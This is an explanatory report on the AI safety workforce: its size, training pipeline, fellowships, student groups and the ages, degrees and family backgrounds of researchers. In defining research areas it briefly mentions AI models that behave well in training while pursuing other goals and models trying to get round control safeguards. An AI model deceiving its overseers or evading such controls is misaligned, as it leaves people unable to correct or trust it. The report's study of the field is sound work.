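# Age, elite education and socioeconomic background of AI safety researchers

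## What AI safety research is and how people enter it

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The field is small, with recent counts ranging from about a thousand to a few thousand people worldwide, depending on who is included. Few universities offer degrees in the subject, and newcomers mostly learn it through short courses, part-time projects and paid fellowships, funded by charities and, more recently, AI companies. This system has a reputation, only partly based on data, for producing people in their twenties who have quantitative degrees from famous universities and whose parents could support them through a year or two of low income.

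Technical safety researchers study AI systems and try to change how they behave. Some do interpretability, which means studying a model's internal computations to work out why it produces its output. Others run evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or will misbehave given the chance. Researchers in AI control design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is trying to get round them. A smaller group does theory and works little or not at all with current models.

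AI policy research, or AI governance, deals with rules and institutions, such as what a law should require of a company that trains a large model, how an agency could check that the company complies, and what two governments could verify about each other. It overlaps with technical safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs people in both.

### How many people do this work

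Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a common reference point, estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. His earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gave figures of roughly 300 and 100 for 2022.

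McAleese listed organisations and estimated a headcount for each. For the 2025 version he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 67 active organisations. The largest are the AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40, but 52 have ten or fewer. His 2022 totals came with ranges of 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for the rest. The 2025 totals have no ranges, and it is probably safest to assume they are about as uncertain.

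The count excludes anyone outside the listed organisations, so a machine-learning professor whose students spend half their time on safety may not appear in it. At the AI companies, McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time, which gives 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader replied that the DeepMind team already had more than 40.

The doubling of technical work since 2022 is also uncertain, because the two totals cover different groups. McAleese's 2022 total included 80 independent researchers, fellows and graduate students, a category missing from the 2025 total. Without those 80, technical work tripled, from about 200 FTEs to 600. But the 2025 list is also longer, and some of the growth is people who were already in the field. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, for example, was founded in 2018 but appears only in the 2025 list, with 20 FTEs.

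The fivefold rise in non-technical work needs even more caution. Of the 489 FTEs in that table, 195 belong to organisations that began in 2023 or later. Nearly 300 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted 86. Some of these organisations grew, but others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, were missing from the earlier list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went from 4 FTEs to 25, although a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work bears on the risks of very advanced AI. The table also includes campaign groups and the 50 FTEs of the European AI Office, so not all of the roughly 500 FTEs are policy researchers.

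One reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that each revision raises the figures for past years, as if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working in the field for some time. If the same is happening now, the reader argued, the true number of technical FTEs is 50 to 100% higher than the current count of 600, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that his model had also changed. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, but in 2025 he gave each one its present headcount for every year it had existed, which by itself inflates the figures for early years. This answers part of the argument, but the count still leaves out people who belong to no listed organisation. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people focused on the most important AI challenges at "only a few thousand".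 The figure of 600 is best read as a low estimate of technical staff at recognised safety organisations in September 2025.

About 40% of those 600 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, which is a major reason experienced people are scarce.

### The usual route in

Most newcomers begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known courses, which are online and philanthropically funded. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he advised applicants to take such a course first to learn basic ideas such as deceptive alignment, the worry that a model could behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. MATS started as a pilot with about five people from an early version of the BlueDot course,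 including Kidd.

University students often enter AI safety through a student group, which runs reading groups and introduces members to people already in the field. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is established enough that McAleese counted it as five FTEs. Kairos, a nonprofit that had three employees until the spring of 2026, trains and supports organisers of such groups at many universities. Donors pay for this work, which is called field-building because it brings people into a research field and trains them.

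The next step is a part-time project that people can fit around their studies or a job. SPAR, a remote programme that Kairos also runs, matches newcomers with a mentor, an established researcher who sets or supervises the work. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, two Berkeley researchers wanted help finding signs of deception inside a model before it acts. Another involved finding regulatory precedents for screening synthetic DNA orders. Some people also take ARENA, a short full-time course in the engineering skills that technical safety work requires.

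The most important step towards getting a job is a full-time fellowship, a fixed-term, usually paid programme of about three months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lasts ten weeks and provides $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and a separate computing budget. Fellows are not employees; Kidd says their money comes as grants from a third party. On the policy side, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lets fellows spend three months at an AI governance research centre, working on a topic of their choice. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* lists tracks in safety, governance and a mixture of the two.

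Philanthropy pays for most of these steps, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. AI companies have begun to pay as well. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing resources and OpenAI mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic has a similar scheme, and Google takes student researchers onto its teams for several months, some of them to work on safety, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

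In spring 2026, people who run such programmes counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected them to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They also found about seven fellowships, with some 300 places, for people who want to manage projects or run organisations. The research figure is a forecast of places, and there are fewer newcomers than places because one person can hold two fellowships in a year. If 2,000 to 2,500 people each worked full-time for three months, they would amount to 500 to 625 full-time equivalents (FTEs). That is about as many as McAleese found in all of technical safety, and his count has no separate category for fellows. The comparison is rough, since some fellows work on policy and some programmes may be part-time.

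The route ends in a job or a grant to work independently. Companies fund their own safety teams, governments fund their institutes, and nonprofits rely largely on grants. Independent researchers apply to Coefficient Giving or to smaller funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 75% of MATS fellows stay on for an extension, usually of six months, and that 80% of the programme's 446 alumni now have permanent work in AI safety, including independent researchers with grants. The 80% figure is MATS's own and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many alumni would have found such work without the programme. It also seems high for a single programme, since it amounts to about 350 people, or a third of the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's count. Either MATS is even more central than its reputation suggests, or McAleese's count is low, or MATS defines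 AI safety jobs too broadly.

### Entering at 20 and at 40

Suppose a 20-year-old mathematics student and a 40-year-old software engineer both decide to go into technical safety research. At first, both can take an online course in the evenings and do a part-time project. But the student also has a campus group, where older students who have been through the fellowships can say which mentors to apply to, while the engineer has to find such people alone.

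A full-time fellowship is harder for the engineer to take than for the student. A summer cohort falls in her vacation, and she can return to her degree in the autumn if nothing comes of it. He must leave his job or get leave for ten weeks, which may be extended by six months. He may have a mortgage and children, and MATS will not be his employer. Some MATS mentors require a timed coding test and others a sample research project of about ten hours, regardless of the applicant's experience. The median MATS fellow is 27, and one recent cohort ranged in age from 18 to somewhere between 55 and 60.

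Students and people with work experience can end up in the same programme. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate in the same technical group as a former machine-learning engineer who came through BlueDot. The undergraduate had already done a project with Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, and had arranged her next post. At that pace, a student can gain two or three research credentials before the age when many people start their first job.

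The 40-year-old's prospects would be different if he had spent those years in government. GovAI invites applications from policy professionals with a record in a neighbouring field, and some fellowships have a senior grade. The senior fellow listed in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the policy institute IAPS, is Yvette Bourcicot, who has more than two decades of experience in national security and technology policy and was a senior civilian official in the US Army. Her earlier career qualified her for the fellowship. A technical applicant of the same age has to show that he can do the new work, and for part of the process he competes with 20-year-olds on the same test.

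### Young, selectively educated, well-off

Descriptions of the AI safety workforce tend to merge the claims that its members are young, attended selective universities, and come from well-off families. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and each calls for a different remedy. A shortage of older people is a reason to recruit from other professions, and a narrow set of universities is a reason to recruit on other campuses. If family money determines who stays, stipends matter more than either kind of recruiting.

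Showing that the field is young would require birth years, or at least the dates of first degrees, for a defined group on a defined date. Fellowship records cover entrants, who in almost any profession are younger than the people already in it, so the median age of MATS fellows is not the median age of AI safety researchers. Age also does not measure experience, since an engineer who switches to AI safety at 40 is new to the field.

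To test the claim about universities, a researcher needs to know where each person earned each degree, with bachelor's degrees and doctorates recorded separately, and needs to define "selective" before looking at the data. Much of the degree information is on LinkedIn and in published CVs, though collecting it takes time. A fellowship's location doesn't show where a fellow studied, since someone can spend ten weeks in Cambridge without ever having studied there. The researcher also needs a comparison group. If machine-learning researchers in general come from the same couple of dozen universities, a high share in AI safety may reflect where machine learning is taught more than whom safety programmes prefer.

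Family background is much harder to determine because people don't list it on their CVs. Measuring it takes a survey that asks about parents' education and occupation, or about household income when the respondent was a teenager. The university people attended can at best suggest how likely a group is to come from well-off families, and it will mislead about many individuals, since selective universities also admit some students from poor families. The survey would also have to include people who tried to enter the field and gave up. If lack of money pushes people out between an unpaid project and a first salary, a survey of working researchers alone will miss them.

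## What is known about researchers' ages, degrees and universities

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers. The evidence on their ages comes mostly from one 2024 survey and a January 2026 interview about MATS fellows. The evidence on degrees is better, though it covers people entering the field through MATS rather than people already working in it. Nobody appears to have published a count of the universities that researchers attended.

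### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers about their age, experience, personality and opinions. Alignment research is the part of technical safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Survey for alignment researchers* (Berg, 2024) announced the short, anonymous questionnaire on 3 February on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal discussion takes place. AE Studio promised to give $40 to a safety charity chosen by each researcher who completed it.

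*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of its approximately 125 respondents were under 30. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The write-up gives no median age, and "most" could mean 55% or 85%.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Nearly all respondents came through the LessWrong post, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or what share of them answered. Researchers who rarely read the forum were unlikely to take part. Respondents who named an employer listed about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both have large safety teams, were not among them, though some respondents may have worked there without saying so.

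One critic on LessWrong expected the respondents to be fairly junior, often without a full-time job in the field, and the organisations they led to be young, poorly funded and sometimes informal. Another worry was that people with less to do are more likely to fill in a survey. The donations give these objections some support. AE Studio's list of payments adds up to $3,720, or 93 donations, and 37 of them went to AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time projects for newcomers. One respondent said the survey had circulated in the Camp's Slack workspace when the Camp's funding was in doubt. This person filled it in largely for the donation and was not sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

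It is unclear why there were only 93 donations for about 125 responses. Some respondents may have named no charity, or AE Studio may have judged about a quarter of the respondents ineligible. Berg and colleagues generally kept the whole sample in their analysis and report that stricter criteria made no statistical difference to their key results.

AE Studio replied to its critics that about 80% of respondents had some funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the sample was full of hobbyists, but a weaker one to the criticism that respondents were junior, since "funding" could mean a three-month stipend. The list of employers doesn't show how senior respondents were either, because an organisation would be listed even if only one respondent worked there.

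Judging roughly by the field's growth, the survey probably has too many newcomers, but not absurdly many. If 40% of respondents had two years or more of experience, 60% had less. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field grows by about 25% a year, a figure he took from McAleese's count. At that rate, if nobody left, 36% of researchers would have arrived in the previous two years. McAleese's totals for technical work, excluding independent researchers and students from the 2022 figure, imply growth of about 44% a year, which would make that share 52%. Departures would raise both percentages because replacements are also new.

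The sample looks less typical by gender, with about nine men for every woman. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* lists 377 men and 126 women among applicants to the seventh MATS cohort, which ran the following winter, a ratio of three to one. Applicants are not the same as working researchers, and MATS also covers some policy work, but a gap this wide suggests that the LessWrong post reached an unusual part of the field. Kidd called the survey "probably not representative" of the field, then added that it might be.

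AE Studio also surveyed effective altruists at the same time. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many AI safety researchers come from it. About 250 people who did not work on technical alignment answered. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of them were over 30 and that about 65% had been involved for two years or more. Both groups answered a forum post from the same company, so some of the bias should cancel out. The finding that alignment researchers were younger than other effective altruists is therefore probably more reliable than either age figure alone.

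The effects don't entirely cancel out, since AI Safety Camp's appeal affected only one of the samples. The second sample has also been criticised. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone with data from much larger surveys of effective altruists called its result on which causes they favour "over-stated".

### Ages of MATS fellows

The newest figures on age come from the same interview with Kidd. He gave a median of 27 for MATS fellows, without saying which cohort it describes, and said the ages were roughly log-normal, which means that most fellows are near the young end and a few are much older. MATS accepts only people who will be 18 before the programme starts. The median implies that more than half the fellows are under 30, which agrees with AE Studio's result.

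Estimating the ages of working researchers from those of fellows takes some guesswork. Someone who was 27 in the summer 2023 cohort is about 30 now, but recent cohorts are larger, with 98 fellows in summer 2025 according to MATS (2025), up from 60 two years earlier. If every cohort had the same median age and nobody left the field, the 446 alumni that Kidd counted would have had a median age of 28 or 29 in January 2026. This estimate leaves out everyone who never took a MATS fellowship, including many mentors and people from academic machine learning, and they are probably older. A median of about 30 for all technical safety researchers would fit the evidence, but nobody has measured it.

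In the United States, people who go straight from school through a bachelor's degree and a PhD often finish in their late twenties, and the typical new PhD is about 30 because many people work or study elsewhere first. The median MATS fellow is therefore about as old as a PhD student partway through the degree, which is an ordinary age for a research trainee. Fellows would be young compared with the permanent staff of a university department, as would any group of trainees.

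Authors at the large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, would make a better comparison for the whole field, since many safety researchers publish there. Papers don't give birth dates, but a researcher could record the year of first publication for several hundred authors of safety papers and an equal number of other authors from the same conference. That would measure experience, which matters more than age for most of the arguments about the workforce. Many first authors in machine learning are PhD students, so the gap in experience might be small among first authors and wider among senior authors, who are usually listed last.

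There is some reason to expect AI safety researchers to be younger than other machine-learning researchers. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about the risks of AI, those with five years of experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. If sympathy leads people to change careers, safety organisations would attract more of the younger researchers even if they advertised to everyone equally. However, many people who are sympathetic to a field never join it.

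### Degrees of fellows and applicants

MATS recorded its fellows' education in some detail for two cohorts. In the summer 2023 cohort of 60, 12% had no bachelor's degree and 13% had a PhD. Another 10% were studying for a PhD and 10% for a master's. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows, and 48% were students, up from 30% in the summer cohort. About 10% had a PhD and, by subtraction, 18% were working towards one. About a fifth had no bachelor's degree. Most of these were undergraduates, and a few had no college education.

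Kidd's figures in January 2026 were similar, with 20% of fellows lacking a bachelor's degree and about 15% holding a PhD. Some of those without a degree had never applied for one. Fellows with PhDs have made up between 10% and 15% in each set of figures. The differences amount to very few people, since 13% of the summer 2023 cohort is eight people and 10% of the next cohort is six. About two-thirds of recent fellows have at least a bachelor's degree but no PhD.

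The applicant data run from cohort 6 (summer 2024) to cohort 10 (summer 2026). The table gives the figures from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, plus a final column that totals the percentages.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
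| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

Up to cohort 9, the share of applicants whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% (about 520 people) to 35% (about 450), while the doctoral share rose from 20% (about 240) to 28% (about 360). The commentary under the original table describes the opposite, a slow trend towards "less formally credentialed applicants" in which the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly.

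Only cohort 10 could support the commentary, and its doctoral figure is almost certainly wrong. It would mean that doctoral applicants halved, to about 180, while the pool grew by 70% and the numbers of bachelor's and master's applicants both rose by half or more. Missing data is the likelier explanation. The analysis leaves out applicants whose education field is blank, and in cohort 10 the four levels add up to only 75%, leaving about 550 people unaccounted for. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them were at that level, to 33%, if all were. It would have stayed at 28% only if four in five of the missing people were doctoral applicants.

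That could easily happen if MATS reworded the question, for example by adding a "PhD in progress" answer that the analysis code did not handle. MATS changed other parts of the form that year, and the overview of the analysis mentions a bug that swapped two panels in a different question. No record confirms that the education question changed, so this explanation is a guess, but the cohort 10 data can't show any trend in degrees.

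The analysis's unclear origin is another reason for caution. The overview (MATS, 2026), generated on 10 May, names no author and is not on the programme's own website. It draws on anonymised applications, mentors' ratings and an alumni survey, and recommends changes to the next round of selection, so whoever produced it had access to MATS's internal records and probably worked for the programme. The technical notes mention saving a problem to "project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did part of the work and might explain why the commentary contradicts its own table. The counts are more trustworthy than the commentary because they come from application records.

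Even the sound figures can't be added across the five cohorts without counting many people more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to cohort 10 said they had applied before. The table also doesn't make clear whether "doctoral" includes people still working on a PhD. If it does, the 28% in cohort 9 is comparable to the 28% of fellows in winter 2023–24 who had a PhD or were studying for one. If it covers only completed doctorates, the applicants are much better credentialed than the fellows. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants, so applicants' degrees are a poor guide to fellows' degrees.

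### Universities

MATS reviews applicants' CVs, so it could probably count its fellows' universities easily, but its demographic analysis covers only gender and race. Some fellowships elsewhere do publish a count. *2024 cohort at a glance*, from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme at Stanford, reports that the programme's 89 scholars hold degrees from 61 institutions, 12 of them outside the United States. Such a count shows little about concentration, because half of the scholars could still have a degree from one of the same five universities.

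A count of where AI safety researchers studied could start from the public staff pages of the 67 technical organisations on McAleese's list. Whoever does the count would copy all the pages on the same day, because staff come and go, and would count people with posts at two organisations once. The records would include each person's universities, the year of their first degree and whether they are still studying. If one assumes that people graduate at about 22, the year gives an approximate age, so the count would also produce the age figures that the field lacks.

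The biggest problem with using published biographies would be missing information. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* gives a short biography of each fellow. The first, of a PhD student in applied physics at Harvard, covers his research in some detail but doesn't mention where he took his first degree. The gaps are not random, because biographies tend to mention the most impressive university. Someone with a first degree from a little-known college and a PhD from Harvard will seem to have studied only at Harvard, and someone who went only to the little-known college may list no university.

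Reporting a range would account for the missing data. Suppose the pages and CVs give a first degree for 60 people out of 100, and 30 of those attended a university on the researcher's list of selective ones. The true share for all 100 is then between 30%, if none of the other 40 attended one, and 70%, if all of them did, though the usual summary would be 50%. LinkedIn profiles would narrow the range, and writing to the remaining people would narrow it further.

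Smaller groups also give less precise results. If a researcher treats one cohort of 98 fellows as a sample of all fellows, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 600 staff, the margin is about four points. A cohort of 98 could show that selective universities dominate, but it would be too small to show whether their share had changed from one year to the next.

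Hiring in academic computer science already depended heavily on university prestige a decade ago, which gives a baseline for this result. *It takes more than merit* (2015) describes a study, led by the University of Colorado Boulder, of where universities hire their professors. Small differences in the prestige of the university where people earned their doctorates greatly affected their chances of a faculty job. The researchers thought the effect too large for differences in the quality of education alone to explain. Safety organisations that recruit from machine-learning departments or rely on professors' recommendations would reproduce some of this sorting even if they ignored where applicants studied. But the study was about professors, and a fellowship that admits people with no degree may sort them quite differently.

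## Recruiting secondary-school and university students

Many people in AI safety first came across the subject in a student group. The founders of the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project to start groups at universities that lack one, cite a 2023 survey of people who work on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. The survey covered people who had ended up in the field, so it can't show how many members of these groups lost interest and did something else.

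### How the Harvard and MIT groups work

Organisers at Harvard and MIT have described their recruiting in unusual detail. Students started the Harvard group in spring 2022, after a semester of giving away books and holding weekly dinners as part of a more general campaign about threats to human survival. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, a founder describes individually emailing people the organisers already knew were interested in AI safety, and following up with each. Nearly all joined. The group admitted only people who were considering a career in alignment, and within three months it had more than 15 active members. They met over dinner on Mondays and spent about half of the two hours reading in silence, so nobody had to prepare.

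That autumn the organisers at both universities opened up to beginners, as they describe in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. They advertised on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected members to message their friends directly. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less emphasis on doing good. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled.

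The next step was a weekly reading and discussion course that the organisers call a fellowship. They extended a seven-week curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, to ten weeks of two-hour meetings, which included time to do the reading. The 13 groups had about ten people each. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. Near the end of term, about 60 of the 130 participants were still coming. Many had left before weeks seven and eight, which covered interpretability, the topic a lot of participants liked best. MIT lost more people than Harvard, perhaps because its group had no office and started later in the term.

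Harvard's group, AISST, expects participants in its current technical course to know basic machine-learning concepts such as gradient descent (*Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*). First-year students who don't know these can catch up at one of the bootcamps that MIT AI Alignment runs outside term.

The two groups also hold a joint weekend retreat every semester. The two retreats of autumn 2022 drew 85 people, including guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the organisers made sure to introduce the most engaged and technically able students to professionals. Several people at each retreat said they were now much more likely to work on alignment or something similar. People often say such things after an intense weekend, and nobody seems to have checked what they did later.

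edwardf8 (2026), in *Are we cooked?*, describes the retreat of March 2026 as a visiting student from Carnegie Mellon. An Anthropic researcher asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. Several speakers argued that AI might automate research within two or three years. Only one of the second day's speakers came from academia, and on the bus back the student argued with other participants about whether an academic career still made sense. The student decided to go to graduate school anyway, but felt "alone" for a couple of days and heard that other people who go to these workshops feel the same.

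After the course and the retreat, a student needs a supervised project. In autumn 2022 the organisers paired 20 students with mentors, and one organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects. Almost none of the students had done research before. The scheme started late, in October, and most students got little done. The same organiser thought the work was useful mostly for learning, and had warned students that some of the projects probably wouldn't help alignment. Students at universities without mentors can apply to SPAR, which had 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, according to Kairos.

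The last step is applying for a full-time fellowship. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports both student groups, runs one. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* offers nine weeks of research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a $10,000 stipend, mentors from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, and free housing for people from out of town. Applications closed on 12 April, two weeks after the spring retreat. A student who joined a reading group in September could therefore be doing paid research by the next summer. Some students take fellowships elsewhere. ERA's list of summer 2025 fellows includes an MIT undergraduate who became interested in AI safety through the MIT group.

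Neither group appears to have published a count of its members' later careers. The founders of the Seeding Initiative write that top students quite often go from "vaguely interested" to a full-time job in the field in 6 to 12 months, but they have a reason to remember the successes because they want to start more groups. The best published numbers are from autumn 2022, when about a quarter of applicants were still attending near the end of the course.

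Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, granted $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the two groups' running costs (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*, 2024). The notice doesn't give the length of the grant. If the money covers two years and the groups enrol 200 new people a year between them, the cost is about $2,900 a person, or less than one month of a MATS stipend. If only half of them finish the course, the cost is about $5,900 per person who finishes.

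### Paying the organisers

More than a dozen organisers at Harvard and MIT each worked over ten hours a week on AI safety groups in autumn 2022, several of them almost full-time. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid students at many universities to organise such groups.

In July 2023 a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy paid some undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year. They could also get $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. Most organisers probably got far less. The terms in Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, which may date from a different year, start at $5,500 to $7,000 a month for full-time organisers in the United States, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year.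 Undergraduates who organised part-time received $21 to $27 an hour, and most grants went to people who worked 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours a week, they would earn $4,400 to $5,700 over a 14-week term. Group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most of this work to Kairos. It said that it likes to pass small grants on to other organisations when it can, and that it still thought student organisers were doing "extremely impactful work". Organisers now apply to Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which pairs them with an experienced organiser for regular calls. Each group gets $500 at first, then a longer-term budget that its leaders draft with their mentor, according to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Groups without a legal entity get a card with a spending cap, whereas Open Philanthropy would have paid the money into an organiser's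 bank account. Kairos said group funding would stay at similar levels, but it offers stipends only to graduate students. Undergraduates, who could earn $24 an hour under the old terms, now seem to get expenses and advice. Kairos says the programme had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025.

Student groups are fragile because their leaders graduate. The University of Southern California had a new group in late 2022, and the Post named New York University among the campuses with a group in 2023. Both groups have probably lapsed, since both universities are on the Seeding Initiative's 2026 list of places where it wants to find founders. By the Initiative's count, only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have a group. It offers to do some of the early organising because the students best suited to the job are often too busy.

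### Programmes for school pupils

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a free course of about two weeks in California for school pupils and people who haven't finished their first year at university. It teaches decision theory, statistics and behavioural economics, according to the EA Forum's *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition*. Applicants write about projects and awards they are proud of instead of sending grades, test scores or recommendation letters, and the organisers look for curiosity and skill at solving hard problems, according to Borderless' *Resumen de SPARC Summer Program*.

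The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a similar programme in Somerset, England, for mathematically talented people aged 16 to 19. Its 2026 session ran from 26 July to 5 August, and teaching, room and board were free. The curriculum includes AI evaluation, game theory, cryptography and logic. AI is a small part of both programmes, and neither seems to have published its cost per pupil or the number of its alumni who work in AI safety.

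Non-Trivial is an online programme for people aged 14 to 20, founded by Peter McIntyre, who previously worked at 80,000 Hours. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes eight weeks of guidance on a research, policy or entrepreneurial project, a $500 scholarship, and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best work. According to the EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*, the scholarship later rose to $2,000, and the programme drew over 25,000 applications in its first year of fellowships.

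Non-Trivial planned to take 350 fellows in 2024, but it cancelled two of its three cohorts to concentrate on hiring, and then missed its hiring targets. If the three cohorts were meant to be equal in size, it took fewer than 120 fellows. If its largest grant, about $1.26 million in October 2023, paid only for 2024, it came to $3,600 for each of the 350 planned fellows, or more than $10,000 for each of 120. Non-Trivial also surveyed former fellows and finalists. Some had published at NeurIPS or co-written a UN report, but only 36% replied, and those with achievements to report were probably more likely to reply. Open Philanthropy recommended a final "exit grant" of $916,374 over two years (Good Ventures, *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant*, 2025).

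The most expensive programme was the Atlas Fellowship, which began in April 2022. It offered a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme to about 100 people aged 14 to 19, and paid $500 to anyone who nominated a successful applicant, according to Atlas Fellowship. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists $5 million in funding from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

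Applicants to Atlas went through a short first form, a written stage of two to five hours and one or more video interviews. The selectors looked for curiosity, initiative, a willingness to change one's mind and intellectual ability. Applicants could show their ability with olympiad medals, a personal project or an SAT score of 1500 or more. Those without such achievements could still get in by doing well on the puzzles in the application. In 2022 Atlas took 111 fellows from 18 countries and ran five 11-day programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

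In February 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was friends with several fellows, estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. That looks about right, since $10 million divided among 111 fellows is about $90,000 each, though Atlas may not have spent the full amount on that year's fellows. The critic argued in *Atlas Fellowship* that a much smaller award would have attracted nearly the same people, and pointed out that SPARC and ESPR already found talented teenagers and that many of their alumni went to universities such as MIT and Oxford.

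The critic also doubted that many fellows needed the money. A fellow replied by citing a co-founder's poll. Of 50 to 60 respondents, seven said their parents were already paying for everything, nine had full scholarships, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. Figures on family finances are rare in this field, so the poll is useful despite its flaws. Half the fellows may not have answered, and those who did had a reason to say they needed money.

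Atlas cut the award to $10,000 for 2023 and closed that November. In the closing letter (Atlas Fellowship, 2023), a co-founder wrote that funders were unlikely to pay for the hundreds of pupils a year he had hoped to reach. FTX had collapsed a year earlier. He also wrote that the programme had succeeded "to a lesser degree" than he had hoped, and that he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly. Atlas doesn't seem to have published what its fellows went on to do. One fellow guessed that about 60 were going to study computer science, mathematics or a related subject, and thought it would take five to ten years to tell whether the programme had worked.

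### Is it worth recruiting people so young?

The most obvious advantage of recruiting young people is that they have more working years ahead of them. Someone who starts at 22 and retires at 65 will work 43 years, compared with 24 for someone who starts at 41. Young people can also change their plans more easily. Non-Trivial says it wants to reach pupils before they make choices that limit their options, such as what to study at university. Student groups are also cheap, since they need food, rooms and some part-time organisers, while a mid-career recruit may need a salary straight away.

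Short timelines are an argument against this. Timelines are a person's estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive, and if it arrives soon, today's pupils may start work too late to matter. Suppose there is a fixed chance *h* each year that useful human work on AI safety stops being possible. The chance that it is still possible after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and adding this up over a person's career gives their expected number of useful years. The table shows this number for three people who retire at 65.

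| Recruit | Starts work | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pupil, 15 | in 7 years | 43 | 32.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| University student, 21 | in 1 year | 43 | 34.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Engineer, 40 | in 1 year | 24 | 21.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

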